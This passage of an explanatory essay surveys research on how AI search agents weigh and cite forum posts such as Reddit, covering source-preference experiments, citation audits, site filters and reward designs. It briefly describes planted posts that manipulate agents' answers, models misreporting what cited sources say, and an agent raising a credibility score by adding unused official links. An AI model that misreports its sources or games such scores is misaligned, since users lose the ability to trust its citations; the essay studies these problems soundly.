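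Wan and colleagues tested models from 2023, which newer ones have since replaced. They also left out each page's web address, date and headings, and told the models to use only the text provided. The models had no direct way to distinguish a health service from a forum, so they could not have preferred the health service.

### Whether the source's name makes a difference

Later experiments did name the sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, place or thing. The tables differed in one detail, such as the person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. Because the facts were invented, the models could not know the answer from training.

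The researchers asked each question with and without naming the tables' sources, which were also invented:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, with no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 70% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user. Its preference for the agency is the difference, 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes any preference the model had for one answer on other grounds.

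The models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The social media users had names in the style that Reddit suggests to new members, such as @GrantedMortal7505, so the result is probably relevant to forums. All the models also preferred a table from any named source to one marked "No source available", and they favoured social media accounts with more followers.

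This result is encouraging but covers a narrow case. An agent can prefer a government page to a forum post only if the search finds both. The two versions in the experiment were also equally plausible and in the same format. On the real web, the forum post may be more vivid and closer to the question, and the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would still prefer the government page.

Models can also take the subject into account. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of items with the same content but different source names. The models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. A sensible reader would behave in roughly the same way, and an agent would need this ability to trust a forum's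 advice on dishwashers but not on antibiotics.

But the models did not always recognise a source under another name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, and in 53% when it saw the X handle. A reputable organisation that posts on a forum under a username could lose much of its advantage. Khan and colleagues also warn that impostors could exploit the models' reliance on names.

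A preference for good sources can lead to bad choices. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including several from 2026, search the web for products, hotels and research papers. To measure preferences fairly, they compared items from different sites that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position in the results. All the models favoured some sites and avoided others, and they largely agreed on which. For example, most preferred Booking.com and none preferred Expedia.

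Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the agent selected only one.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | How often the agent chose the worse item (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

Differences between the sites, such as how well they handle refunds, could justify some of this preference. But the sites' names also influenced the models' choices. When the researchers changed only the site name on an item, the models selected it more often with a preferred site's name than with an avoided site's name.

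The study did not cover forums, so it doesn't show whether agents favour or avoid Reddit. It does show how training could produce such a preference. Song and colleagues trained models on pairs of items, one better than the other. When the better item usually came from the same site, the models learned to prefer that site. Similarly, training an agent mostly on shopping questions, where forum posts by owners are often the best evidence, could teach it to prefer forums in general. The agent might then rely on them for medical questions too, unless its training also included enough cases where the forum was wrong.

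### Repeated claims and planted posts

Schuster and colleagues also found an easy way to overturn the models' preference for institutions. They set a government agency's table against a social media claim, which they presented in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different users | 34 points |
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30 points |
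| One table, with both users named above it | 6 points |

When the table appeared twice, all the models switched to the social media version. It made little difference whether the second copy came from a new person. When two people supported the claim but the text appeared only once, the models stayed with the government version, so they were responding to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed.

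It would be reasonable to count independent witnesses, but not copies of the same account. Forum posts get copied to other sites, quoted in replies and summarised in articles, so a search may return the same mistake several times. If the agent retrieves four pages that repeat the amoxicillin story and one from a health service, the story has an advantage even though all four pages rest on one man's recovery. Schuster and colleagues had the models choose between fixed answers without reasoning first, so an agent that reasons about where each page got its information might do better. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore their original preferences.

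Almost anyone can write on a forum, so people can plant posts there to change what agents tell their users. Wan and colleagues found that some edits raised passages' win rates and changed the models' answers without changing the evidence. They note that companies could use these findings to promote their products. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) examines how manipulated web content can win an agent's endorsement. It also scores how credible the agent's answer would appear to a reader who does not know the subject, whether or not the answer is correct. That score matters because a user is more likely to notice a planted claim in a clumsy answer than in a careful one with caveats and citations.

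## How often agents cite forums, and for which questions

A mistaken or planted forum post can mislead an agent's users only if the agent retrieves it, so developers need to know how often agents read forums and how often they cite them. Published figures vary widely, mostly because they are counts of different things.

### What each figure counts

An agent can have several accurate forum citation rates, depending on what is counted. Suppose it gives 100 answers with 10 citations each, and 10 of those answers cite one forum page each. Forums then account for 1% of the 1,000 citations, but 10% of the answers cite a forum. If the agent's searches returned 500 forum pages in total, it cited 2% of the forum pages it retrieved.

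The share of answers that cite a forum measures how often users will see a forum link, and the share of citations that point to forums measures how much of the visible evidence comes from them. The share of retrieved forum pages that are cited measures how often the agent uses a forum page as evidence after finding it.

Real data also show a gap between a site's share of citations and the share of answers that cite it. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak et al., 2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims, each worded in six ways, for 600 answers per assistant. GPT-5 linked to Reddit in 231 of its 12,103 citations, or 1.9%. Those links could have appeared in up to 39% of its answers. The share is lower if some answers linked to Reddit more than once, but it could still be many times 1.9%. Only 2.0% of GPT-5's sources had a low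 credibility rating, yet 15% of its answers cited at least one disinformation site.

Estimates of how often agents cite forums also depend on how researchers run their tests. Some use the consumer app, while others use the programming interface (API) that OpenAI sells to developers, which may search differently. Studies differ in whether they require the model to search or let it decide, and in whether they count only Reddit or all social media, which can include Facebook and YouTube. The mix of questions affects the results too, since shopping and tax questions lead to different sites.

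Figures also go out of date quickly. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, ran the same queries twice, about two months apart. Only 18% of the source pages for Google's AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% of the pages in Google's ordinary results.

### Independent audits

The lowest figure comes from questions that people had asked on Reddit. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) took posts from 20 communities where people seek advice on money, health, law, work and family, and had a language model shorten each one into a search query. They put 1,000 of these queries to GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, once with search required and once with search optional. Reddit received 18 of the 4,932 citations, or 0.4%.

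| | Citations | To Reddit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, search required | 2,105 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5, search required | 2,065 | 7 | 0.3% |
| Both models, search optional | 762 | 11 | 1.4% |

The last row is the total minus the first two rows. Its higher share could mean that the models chose to search when a question suited forums, but 11 citations are too few to tell. When search was optional, GPT-4o mini searched for only 3.6% of the queries and GPT-5 for 20.0%, so most people asking for advice would have received an answer based on training alone. The models cited institutions such as the US tax authority, Britain's National Health Service and the Mayo Clinic much more often than forums.

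Vykopal and colleagues used the consumer apps in the second half of 2025 and turned search on for every question. The claims they studied came from fact-checking organisations and covered health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local news from various countries.

| Assistant | Citations | Share to Reddit | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8,416 | 2.6% | 75.2% | 2.3% |
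| GPT-5 | 12,103 | 1.9% | 71.4% | 2.0% |
| Perplexity | 3,592 | at most 1.4% | 86.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen Chat | 4,587 | at most 1.0% | 80.0% | 1.1% |

Reddit was GPT-4o's second most cited site, after Wikipedia, and GPT-5's third. It was not among the ten most cited sites for Perplexity or Qwen Chat, so the table gives only upper limits for them. Qwen Chat did still cite pages written by users, and its most cited site was Facebook, with 3.1% of its citations.

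GPT-5 therefore cited Reddit between five and six times as often in the app as through the API. The difference in questions probably does not explain this, because we would expect advice questions taken from Reddit to lead back there more often than claims about vaccines or the war. The app may have access to Reddit pages that the API does not, or OpenAI may have changed its search system between the two studies. Either way, figures for ChatGPT may not apply to agents built on the API.

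Even 2% is low compared with ordinary search. In September 2025, Kirsten and colleagues compared Google's ordinary results with those of five AI search systems on 4,706 queries. Social media and forums made up as much as 35% of Google's ordinary results, depending on the set of questions. The two versions of GPT-4o cited few such sites and relied heavily on company websites and encyclopedias. The percentages are approximate because a language model categorized the sites by domain name, but the difference is large.

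People who switch from Google to ChatGPT will therefore probably see fewer forum pages, and may find them harder to recognise. Search results list a Reddit thread separately under its own name, while an agent merges its content with other sources in a paragraph.

### How reliable the cited pages are

A low share of forum citations is reassuring only if the agent cites more reliable sources instead. To measure this, Vykopal and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades about 8,000 domains for factual reliability. They added their own categories, counting government sites and research publications as credible and social media as "mixed".

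Reddit falls between the credible and low-credibility groups, so a Reddit link lowers an assistant's share of credible sources without raising its share of low-credibility ones. About 27% of GPT-5's sources were in this middle group, but social media accounted for only 4.3% of its citations, so most of the group must have been other sites. Even if every forum link had been replaced with a government page, GPT-5 would still have had a smaller share of credible sources than Perplexity.

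Ratings for whole sites are also crude, because every Reddit thread gets the same rating, whether it is about dishwashers or antibiotics. They are more useful for spotting sites that are bad on almost every subject, and the assistants cited few of those. But when Qwen Chat cited one, about 60% of the factual statements in its answer rested on such sources, so a small share of bad citations can do more harm than the percentage suggests.

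GPT-5 automatically switched to a slower "thinking" mode for 58 of its 600 answers. In those answers, 85.8% of sources were credible and 0.4% had low credibility, compared with 69.8% and 2.2% in the rest. The extra reasoning may have helped it choose better pages, or it may have switched modes more often on questions with better sources available. Running the same questions in both modes would show whether the reasoning helped.

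On questions about politicians, Google's AI systems cited slightly less credible sources than its ordinary search. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Sources with medium or low credibility made up 10.6% of the rated sources in ordinary results, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. Only about half the sources had a rating, and very few were rated low, so the gap between ordinary search and AI Overviews is little cause for concern. The gap for Gemini is more noticeable, and Gemini relied more on Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis, and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model.

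Grokipedia is part of a wider change in what agents can cite. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classed about 16% of the pages as AI-generated, with the highest share on environmental questions.

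The 16% figure is not an error rate, because an AI-written page can be accurate and a detector will misjudge some pages. But who wrote a page matters more for a forum than for an encyclopedia. The main reason to cite an owner's post about a dishwasher is that the owner has used it. If a language model wrote the post, nobody had the experience it describes, even if it reads like a real review.

### Pages that ChatGPT retrieves but does not cite

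Marketing firms publish much larger datasets than academics do, because their clients want AI systems to mention them. The firms also sell tools and advice for getting mentioned, so they have a reason to say that citations matter and that their causes can be discovered. The prompts they choose may also differ from what ordinary users ask.

The firm Ahrefs analysed 1.4 million ChatGPT prompts. According to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for search marketers, ChatGPT cited about half of all the pages it retrieved, but only 1.93% of those from a dedicated Reddit source, separate from its general web search. That source accounted for 67.8% of the uncited pages.

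The article dates the data to February 2025, but this must be a mistake, because the prompts went to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI didn't release until December 2025. The data is probably from February 2026.

These figures are enough to work out how much Reddit material ChatGPT retrieved. If half of all retrieved pages went uncited and 67.8% of those came from the Reddit source, then uncited Reddit pages made up about 34% of everything retrieved:

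0.5 × 0.678 = 0.339

They were 98.07% of the pages from that source, so the source supplied about 35% of all retrieved pages:

0.339 ÷ 0.9807 = 0.346

The Reddit source supplied about a third of the pages ChatGPT retrieved. ChatGPT cited 1.93% of those Reddit pages, or about 0.7% of all retrieved pages. Since it cited half of all the pages it retrieved, the Reddit source accounted for about 1.3% of its citations. These figures leave out Reddit pages that came through the general web search, so Reddit's true shares of retrieved pages and of citations are probably somewhat higher.

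Ahrefs concludes that ChatGPT uses Reddit to understand topics and gauge consensus but almost never credits it. This goes further than the data, because a system can retrieve a page and ignore it. Testing for influence would mean removing the Reddit pages and checking whether the answers changed. Researchers have similarly altered passages to find out whether a model used the ones it cited.

If Ahrefs is right, a low citation rate for forums would be bad for users, because an agent that took its advice from a forum but cited a company's website would look more reliable than it was. Nobody could trace a mistake back to the thread. Developers can check for this by logging the pages their agents retrieve alongside the citations, but an outside auditor who sees only the citations will miss most of the forum material.

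In August 2026, a search marketing practitioner captured the traffic behind two ChatGPT answers, and Search Engine Journal republished the results. The first question was a request for tips on selling through Whatnot, a live auction marketplace, and the second was for the best AI software for live customer support chats.

| | Selling on Whatnot | Live chat software |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 71 | 221 |
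| Reddit threads among them | 48 | 84 |
| Citations in the answer | 8 | 11 |
| Citations of Reddit | 6 | 0 |

For the Whatnot question, ChatGPT restricted its query to one Reddit community, r/whatnotapp, and allowed results up to ten years old. It didn't cite most of the threads it retrieved, but three quarters of its citations were to Reddit. For the software question, ChatGPT retrieved even more threads and cited none.

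One practitioner captured these four queries from a single account in one week. Two retrieved nothing from Reddit, including one that did not trigger a search at all. Such a small sample can't establish how often answers draw on Reddit, but it does show that some answers can rest almost entirely on a forum even when the average is one or two per cent.

### Two falls in ChatGPT's Reddit citations

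ChatGPT's citations of Reddit fell in September 2025 and again in summer 2026. The first fall came midway through the period Vykopal and colleagues studied and in the same month as Kirsten and colleagues' main tests, so both studies' figures may not describe ChatGPT as it was a few months earlier.

Southern (2026), in *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained*, used data from Promptwatch, a company that tracks AI citations, to report the second fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit, a sharp drop in August. Southern found that the common explanation did not fully establish the cause.

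One explanation is that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, stopped ranking Reddit for ordinary commercial queries, a change noticed by the search specialist Ryan Jones. Many people in the industry assume that ChatGPT gets its web results from Bing, in which case Reddit would have disappeared from both. The practitioner writing in Search Engine Journal checked six queries on Bing and found no Reddit links in the results. One of the six was "whatnot seller tips", for which ChatGPT had just retrieved 48 Reddit threads, so ChatGPT must have another way of reaching Reddit. Bing could still be one of several suppliers, and losing its Reddit results could reduce citations without eliminating them.

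Jenny Halasz, another search specialist, suggested that Reddit had restricted OpenAI's access. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may collect. Reddit's public version forbids all crawling, but verified partners receive a more permissive one. The practitioner requested the file under the names of several crawlers, and Reddit refused the requests under some of OpenAI's crawler names but not others. This test is weak evidence about the real crawlers, because Reddit also refused a request under the name of Google's crawler, which evidently does have access. Reddit seems to check where a request comes from as well as the name on it.

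The timing also counts against lost access as the explanation. Reddit's restrictions had been in place for about two years, but citations had fallen only about three weeks earlier. Lost access also cannot explain why ChatGPT cited none of the 84 threads it retrieved for the software question.

A third possibility is that OpenAI changed how ChatGPT chooses which retrieved pages to cite. This fits the software question, but Ahrefs had found the same pattern months earlier, when ChatGPT already left nearly all pages from its Reddit source uncited. That pattern alone can't explain a sudden drop in August. Something else would have had to change, such as how ChatGPT treated Reddit pages found through general web search. To identify it, researchers would need records of the pages retrieved and cited for the same questions before and after the drop.

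Some drops in Reddit citations may have little to do with Reddit. Search Engine Journal reported that the firm Resoneo linked an earlier update, GPT-5.3 Instant, to a 20% decrease in the number of sites ChatGPT cited per answer. If an agent cites fewer sites of every kind, fewer of its answers will contain a Reddit link, even if Reddit's share of the citations stays the same. Anyone tracking forum citations should therefore record both the share of answers that contain a forum link and forums' share of all citations.

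### Licences and blocked crawlers

Two agents with the same judgement can cite forums at very different rates if only one has permission to read them. OpenAI and Reddit announced a partnership in May 2024 that gives OpenAI access to Reddit's data. ChatGPT's dedicated Reddit source may depend on this agreement, although the traffic does not show whether a thread came from licensed data, OpenAI's own index or an ordinary crawl. For a small developer without a licence, Reddit's robots.txt file forbids all crawling. If that developer's agent never cites Reddit, its silence is not evidence of whether it can recognise a weak source.

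Google's systems show the effect of permission more clearly. Websites can block Google-Extended in their robots.txt file, which stops Google from training future Gemini models on their content and from using that content as a source in Gemini's answers. Grossman and colleagues compared the sources of Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini on thousands of queries in December 2025. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all blocked Google-Extended, and Gemini never cited them.

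The same setting also removed much better sources. Gemini never cited the BBC, Reuters, *Nature*, the *New York Times* or 17 other well-known publishers that had blocked it, although both Google Search and AI Overviews retrieved each of them for at least 20 queries. Blocking therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent's sources more reliable, because it can remove news reports and scientific papers as well as forum posts, leaving the agent with whatever competing sites have published.

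Sites that blocked Google-Extended also appeared less often among AI Overviews' citations than in ordinary search results. This is harder to explain, because Google says the setting does not affect AI Overviews. The sites that block it may differ from other sites in ways that Grossman and colleagues' analysis did not capture, or AI Overviews may share part of Gemini's selection process.

Comparing agents starts with finding out which sites each one could have cited. A difference in how often an agent cites the forum pages and the other pages it retrieved is better evidence of how it chooses sources than its overall rate of citing forums.

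### Products and personal experience

Shopping questions are among the most likely to make an agent search the web. In Kirsten and colleagues' tests, the version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search hardly ever did so, except on questions about products and recent government actions. The software question produced no forum citations, even though shoppers often want owners' opinions, which forums should be good for. The GPT-4o versions tended to cite companies' own sites.

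People asking about personal experience, such as what the weeks after a diagnosis feel like or how another parent handled a similar problem, may get even less from forums. No official source can answer such questions well, but GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 usually answered advice questions without searching, and cited institutions when they did search.

Reddit Answers, Reddit's own AI search tool, is limited to content from Reddit. Goyal and colleagues asked it 10,000 questions, three times each, and examined which comments it selected from the threads it found. The median selected comment scored higher than 91% of the comments in its thread. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 0.5% of those selected, compared with 5.1% of all comments.

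High scores may filter out nonsense, but they also reflect early visibility. The median selected comment appeared 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the others. A very useful comment can miss most of the votes because it comes late, such as an owner's report after a year that the dishwasher now rattles.

The tool also favoured formal comments over personal ones, then removed much of the remaining personal voice. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the comments it quoted and 0.06% in its answers. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 also used far fewer of these words than the Reddit comments did, so the change isn't unique to this tool.

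Losing the first-person wording affects how a reader judges the evidence. Readers know to treat "I felt normal again after three weeks" as one person's report, which cannot support the general claim "Recovery takes about three weeks." Reddit Answers links its quotations to the original comments, so a careful reader can still find the personal reports, but the surrounding text no longer identifies them as personal.

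### Health and contested claims

The evidence suggests that agents usually find good sources on health questions. In Vykopal and colleagues' audit, low-credibility sites made up 0% to 1.3% of sources on health claims, depending on the assistant. PubMed, a database of medical research, was GPT-5's second most cited site. An agent would not usually answer a question about flu by citing the man who took leftover amoxicillin.

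But the audit covered claims that fact-checkers had already investigated. An assistant asked about a famous vaccine rumour can find several articles debunking it, but there may be no reliable page about an unusual combination of symptoms. The health figures are therefore probably too optimistic for rare questions, which are also the ones people take to forums when official advice doesn't cover them.

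The assistants cited worse sources on contested political claims. Of the 337 disinformation pages the four assistants cited, 129 concerned the war in Ukraine and 88 concerned climate change, the second most common topic. About three quarters of the pages on the war had links to Russian propaganda outlets. GPT-4o had the highest rate on any one topic, with low-credibility sites making up 4.6% of its sources on the war. Overall, the assistants cited forums and other social media more often than these sites, but a Reddit argument about the war poses a different risk from a state propaganda site, because the argument may at least contain replies that disagree.

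The user's wording had a smaller effect than the topic. When the user seemed to believe the claim, the average share of credible sources fell by 1.6 percentage points, while the share of low-credibility sources did not change significantly.

Local claims were also difficult, probably because few English-language sites cover topics such as a rumour about contaminated milk in Kenya or one about a new rule for Turkish driving licences. Most assistants rarely cited low-credibility sources, but the share of credible sources fell to 66% for Qwen Chat and 79% for Perplexity. An assistant that finds few good pages has to use mediocre ones or say that it found too little.

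Questions about events that have not happened yet are an extreme case. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won. Google's AI Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but the only one that reported his win was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. Google showed AI Overviews for only 8.1% of trending queries, which suggests that it may already withhold them when reliable reports have yet to appear.

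### When a forum is the best source there is

The practitioner in Search Engine Journal guesses that the two ChatGPT questions turned out so differently because practical knowledge about selling on Whatnot is concentrated in one Reddit community, while software companies publish prices, documentation and comparison pages that compete with forum threads. On this view, ChatGPT cited the forum only when there was no better source.

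The first half of this is convincing. One tip ChatGPT took from r/whatnotapp was not to start valuable items at $1. Sellers who have lost money that way know the risk firsthand. Whatnot's help centre, which ChatGPT also cited, is the right source for the marketplace's rules, but a company that runs auctions has less reason to dwell on how sellers lose money in them. A seller who doubts the advice can also test it cheaply on one item.

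The second half is more doubtful. A software company's website is the best source for its prices and features, but a poor one for whether its product is better than its competitors' or whether its support staff answer the phone. Customers on a forum may know more about both, so zero forum citations out of eleven could be a mistake. An answer to "which is best?" that cites only pages from businesses with something to sell may be cherry-picked, even if the pages are professional and the quotations accurate.

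It could also be sensible caution. Companies have more reason to plant favourable posts in threads about popular software than in a small community of auction sellers, and an agent can't easily tell a satisfied customer from an employee. It would do better to take the price from the company's page and look for recurring complaints in several independent threads, making clear which source each claim came from.

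Whether a forum citation is good often depends on what the poster could observe. Forum members can report accurately what happened to them and still be wrong about why. An owner can hear a dishwasher rattle, but someone who recovers from flu can't observe what cured them.

Counting forum reports can mislead an agent even when each report is accurate. People whose dishwashers rattle are more likely to start a thread than people whose dishwashers work, so 50 complaints show that the fault exists, but not that most machines have it. Similarly, a patient can read forum posts to learn what drowsiness from a medicine was like for some people who took it, and these posts may be worth citing, but the patient needs clinical trial data to learn how many people it affects.

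## Restraining what an agent cites

An agent that never cited forums would avoid citing a man's post about taking leftover amoxicillin, but it would also have little to offer a Whatnot seller or someone with a rattling dishwasher. Developers can restrain what an agent cites before it searches, during its training, while it writes, and when it decides whether to answer, but every method loses some good answers along with the bad ones.

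### Lists of sites

Lists of allowed or blocked sites take effect before the agent reads anything. Developers using Claude's search tool can attach an allowlist, which limits results to the sites on it, or a blocklist, which removes the sites on it. Anthropic doesn't allow both in the same request. Each entry also covers the site's subdomains, so blocking reddit.com blocks old.reddit.com too. OpenAI's search tool has similar filters, and LangChain, which makes software for building agents, gives a limit of 100 sites for its allowlist.

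The list is part of each request, so a developer can change the list from one question to the next. A program might send medical questions with an allowlist of health services and journals, and product questions with no list. The program would have to sort the questions correctly, and some fit both groups, such as whether residue from a dishwasher tablet can cause a rash.

Blocklists can also fail. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported that blocked sites still appeared among the model's sources in 13 of 213 tests, or 6%. This is one person's unconfirmed report, but it is a better forum source than most because the developer could observe the fault directly and anyone with access to the tool can repeat the test. Developers who rely on a blocklist should check the pages the model consulted for blocked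 sites.

A blocklist can miss copies of a blocked site's articles. Blocking the *Onion* would not have stopped Google's AI Overview from recommending that people eat rocks, because the Overview linked to a software company's copy of the article. The supply of forum pages can also change while the blocklist stays the same, as ChatGPT's falling Reddit citations may illustrate.

Menick and colleagues considered limiting GopherCite to an allowlist of trusted sites. They rejected the idea because no list would cover every claim that users ask about, and because even fairly good sources such as Wikipedia contain errors and biases.

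"Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes" tested a version of GopherCite that could use only Wikipedia, in effect an allowlist with one entry. When each version picked the best of 64 answers to Natural Questions, raters found 75% of the Wikipedia version's answers supported and plausible, against 80% for the version that used Google. When each version gave only one answer per question, the Wikipedia version did better, at 58% to 50%. The margins of error are six to eight points, so neither difference is clear. Natural Questions is also an especially favourable test for this restriction, because its reference answers come from Wikipedia. On questions about selling at live auctions, a Wikipedia-only agent would have almost nothing to quote.

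A list of sites also ignores the subject of the question. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, instead used a table that scores six kinds of publication from 1 to 5 for each of ten subjects. Panels of ten specialists per subject checked the scores. A personal blog can be acceptable for an everyday cooking question but not for a medical one. A developer could use such a table to filter search results, so an agent could treat the same forum differently for questions about dishwashers and about flu.

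Seo and colleagues applied the table to 761,495 citations that ten models gave when answering questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities. The models received no instructions about sources, so the results show their default behaviour. About 27% of citations went to a kind of source unsuitable for the subject, and the rate nearly doubled on subjects such as health and money, where mistakes do the most harm.

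Choosing suitable sources did not go together with reporting them accurately.

| Model | Unsuitable source | Source misreported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 30.1% | 12.3% |

If the two kinds of failure are independent within each model, about 53% of GPT-5's citations and 61% of Claude Haiku's avoid both. A developer who wanted to avoid both might well pick Claude Haiku, even though GPT-5 cites better sources. The misreporting rates may be overestimates, because the judge saw only the text a crawler had collected, and a claim could have come from a part of the page the crawler missed.

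As the number of citations per response grew, the share from unsuitable sources rose from 22% to 31%, while misreporting fell from 35% to 28%. Agents may run out of suitable pages to cite. Telling an agent to cite more could therefore make its sources worse.

Seo and colleagues attribute 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality to differences between the five companies that provide the models, and suspect that the companies' search systems are the cause. But they tested only ten models, and sorting ten models into five groups at random would account for nearly half of the variation. The companies also train their models differently, which could explain some of the differences. Even so, a developer should compare search suppliers before paying for retraining, since changing supplier is much cheaper.

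### Teaching raters about sources

During training, developers can try to teach an agent which sources to avoid. Nakano and colleagues had WebGPT's raters grade the trustworthiness of every reference an answer relied on before they judged any of its claims. For the final choice between two answers, raters had five considerations in rough order of importance:

1. whether the answer contained unsupported information
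2. whether it answered the main question
3. whether it offered other helpful information
4. how coherent it was, and whether its citations had errors
5. how much irrelevant material it contained

Under this order, raters should usually have preferred an answer that admitted it could not settle the main question to one that settled it with a dubious forum post. That rule is sensible for medical questions but could be too strict for questions about dishwashers, unless raters accepted that a forum can be a reliable source for what its members have seen.

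The comparisons took about 3,600 hours in total. Five of the 56 contractors supplied around half of all the data, including the demonstrations, so anything WebGPT learned about which sources to trust came largely from them. The researchers and the raters chose the same answer overall 74% of the time, but that figure does not show whether they agreed about sources.

More specific instructions might help. In a test with Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues had raters judge the same conversations against one general rule forbidding harmful statements and against a set of specific rules. The raters agreed more on whether the agent had broken any specific rule (0.53) than on whether it had broken the general one (0.37), where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

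A reward model also learned more from specific rules. Glaese and colleagues measured how often a model ranked a conversation that broke a rule below one that did not. A model that evaluated each rule separately did so 85% of the time, compared with 77% for one that learned only whether the agent had broken any rule. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

These rules were about harm, but the same approach could work for sources. "Do not use one person's recovery as evidence that a drug works" is easier to apply consistently than "use trustworthy sources". But specific rules leave gaps. When raters had only the general rule to guide their probing of Sparrow, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered, so a developer would also need a general rule.

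### Questions chosen to attract bad pages

Raters can penalise bad sources only if the agent cites some during training. Nakano and colleagues suggested training WebGPT on questions chosen to make it fail, with close attention to how raters judged the sources. Menick and colleagues made a similar suggestion after GopherCite quoted an advertising slogan as fact.

Sparrow's training gives some reason to expect this to work. Participants who tried to make the agent break one specific rule succeeded more often than those given only the general rule, especially on financial advice, which few people thought of on their own. Adding such conversations to the training data reduced rule-breaking, and combining them with a reward for following the rules reduced it further.

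A developer could do the same with sources by collecting questions whose top search results include a joke, a copied rumour or a sales page. Nobody has shown with Sparrow or WebGPT that this improves the choice of sources. Training on these questions could also teach an agent to distrust forums in general, so the training set should include questions on which the forum is right and the official page is unhelpful.

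### Scoring credibility

Rating sources by hand is slow, so some developers have a language model do it. *DREAM* (2026), a method for evaluating research agents, scores each site an agent cites from 1 to 10. Government agencies and leading universities get 9 or 10, established news organisations 7 or 8, and social media and unverified blogs 1 to 3. A low-scoring site keeps its score even if the cited page fully supports the claim.

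This catches a fault that tests of support miss, but it would make a poor reward for training a general agent. An owners' forum would score low even on the question its members are best placed to answer. *DREAM* also counts each site once per report, however often the agent cites it. Suppose a report cites a forum 20 times and a ministry and a university once each, and the sites score 2, 9 and 9 respectively. The average over sites is 6.7, but the average over citations is 2.6. An agent trained on the average over sites could raise its score by adding a few official links that it hardly used.

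Middling sources are the hardest to grade. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), an artificial internet for testing agents, allows each site any credibility score from 0 to 1. In pilot tests, models had trouble telling sites scored between 0.4 and 0.6 from better and worse ones, so the main experiments left those sites out. Many forums probably belong in that middle range because they contain both good and bad threads. Scoring each page would suit them better than scoring the whole site, but the grader would then have to judge the post itself.

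### Rewarding independent sources

Counting independent sources avoids having to grade each one. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) labels an answer from 1 to 7 by asking up to six questions in order. The label is the number of the first question the answer fails, or 7 if it passes all six.

| | Question |
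|---|---|
| 1 | Does a main claim cite a relevant page? |
| 2 | Do at least two cited pages support the claim? |
| 3 | Do those pages go back to at least two independent origins? |
| 4 | If the retrieved pages conflict, does the answer acknowledge it? |
| 5 | If the pages agree, does the answer claim no more than they show? If they conflict, does it attribute each view to its source? |
| 6 | If the pages conflict, does the answer weigh their authority, dates and consistency? |

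The third question is about copies. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed a check that the final answer was correct, but a third of them (85) cited several pages that came from a single source. A user who saw three such links would reasonably have taken them for three independent pieces of evidence.

They then trained a model to write better-supported answers. The search results stayed fixed, so the model could improve only by using them differently. A small reward model assigned the label, and the reward was

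reward = (label − 1) ÷ 6

On 512 sets of search results, the average label given by a separate judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The share of answers labelled 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. This is good evidence that training can change how an agent uses conflicting and duplicated pages. Zhao and colleagues say that the label does not measure truth. Because the search results were fixed, the experiment also cannot show whether an agent would learn to search for better pages.

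The order of the questions can also favor weak sources over authoritative ones. An answer about flu that cites only a health service's page fails the second question, so it gets a label of 2 and a reward of 0.17. If another answer cites two unconnected men who each took amoxicillin and recovered, and the search found no page that disagrees, it reaches question 5. A strict judge would fail it there for drawing too much from two recoveries, but a lenient one would give it 7, the top label, because authority matters only when pages conflict. For medical questions, a developer should add a check on the kind of source before the check on the number of sources.

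### Instructions on source quality

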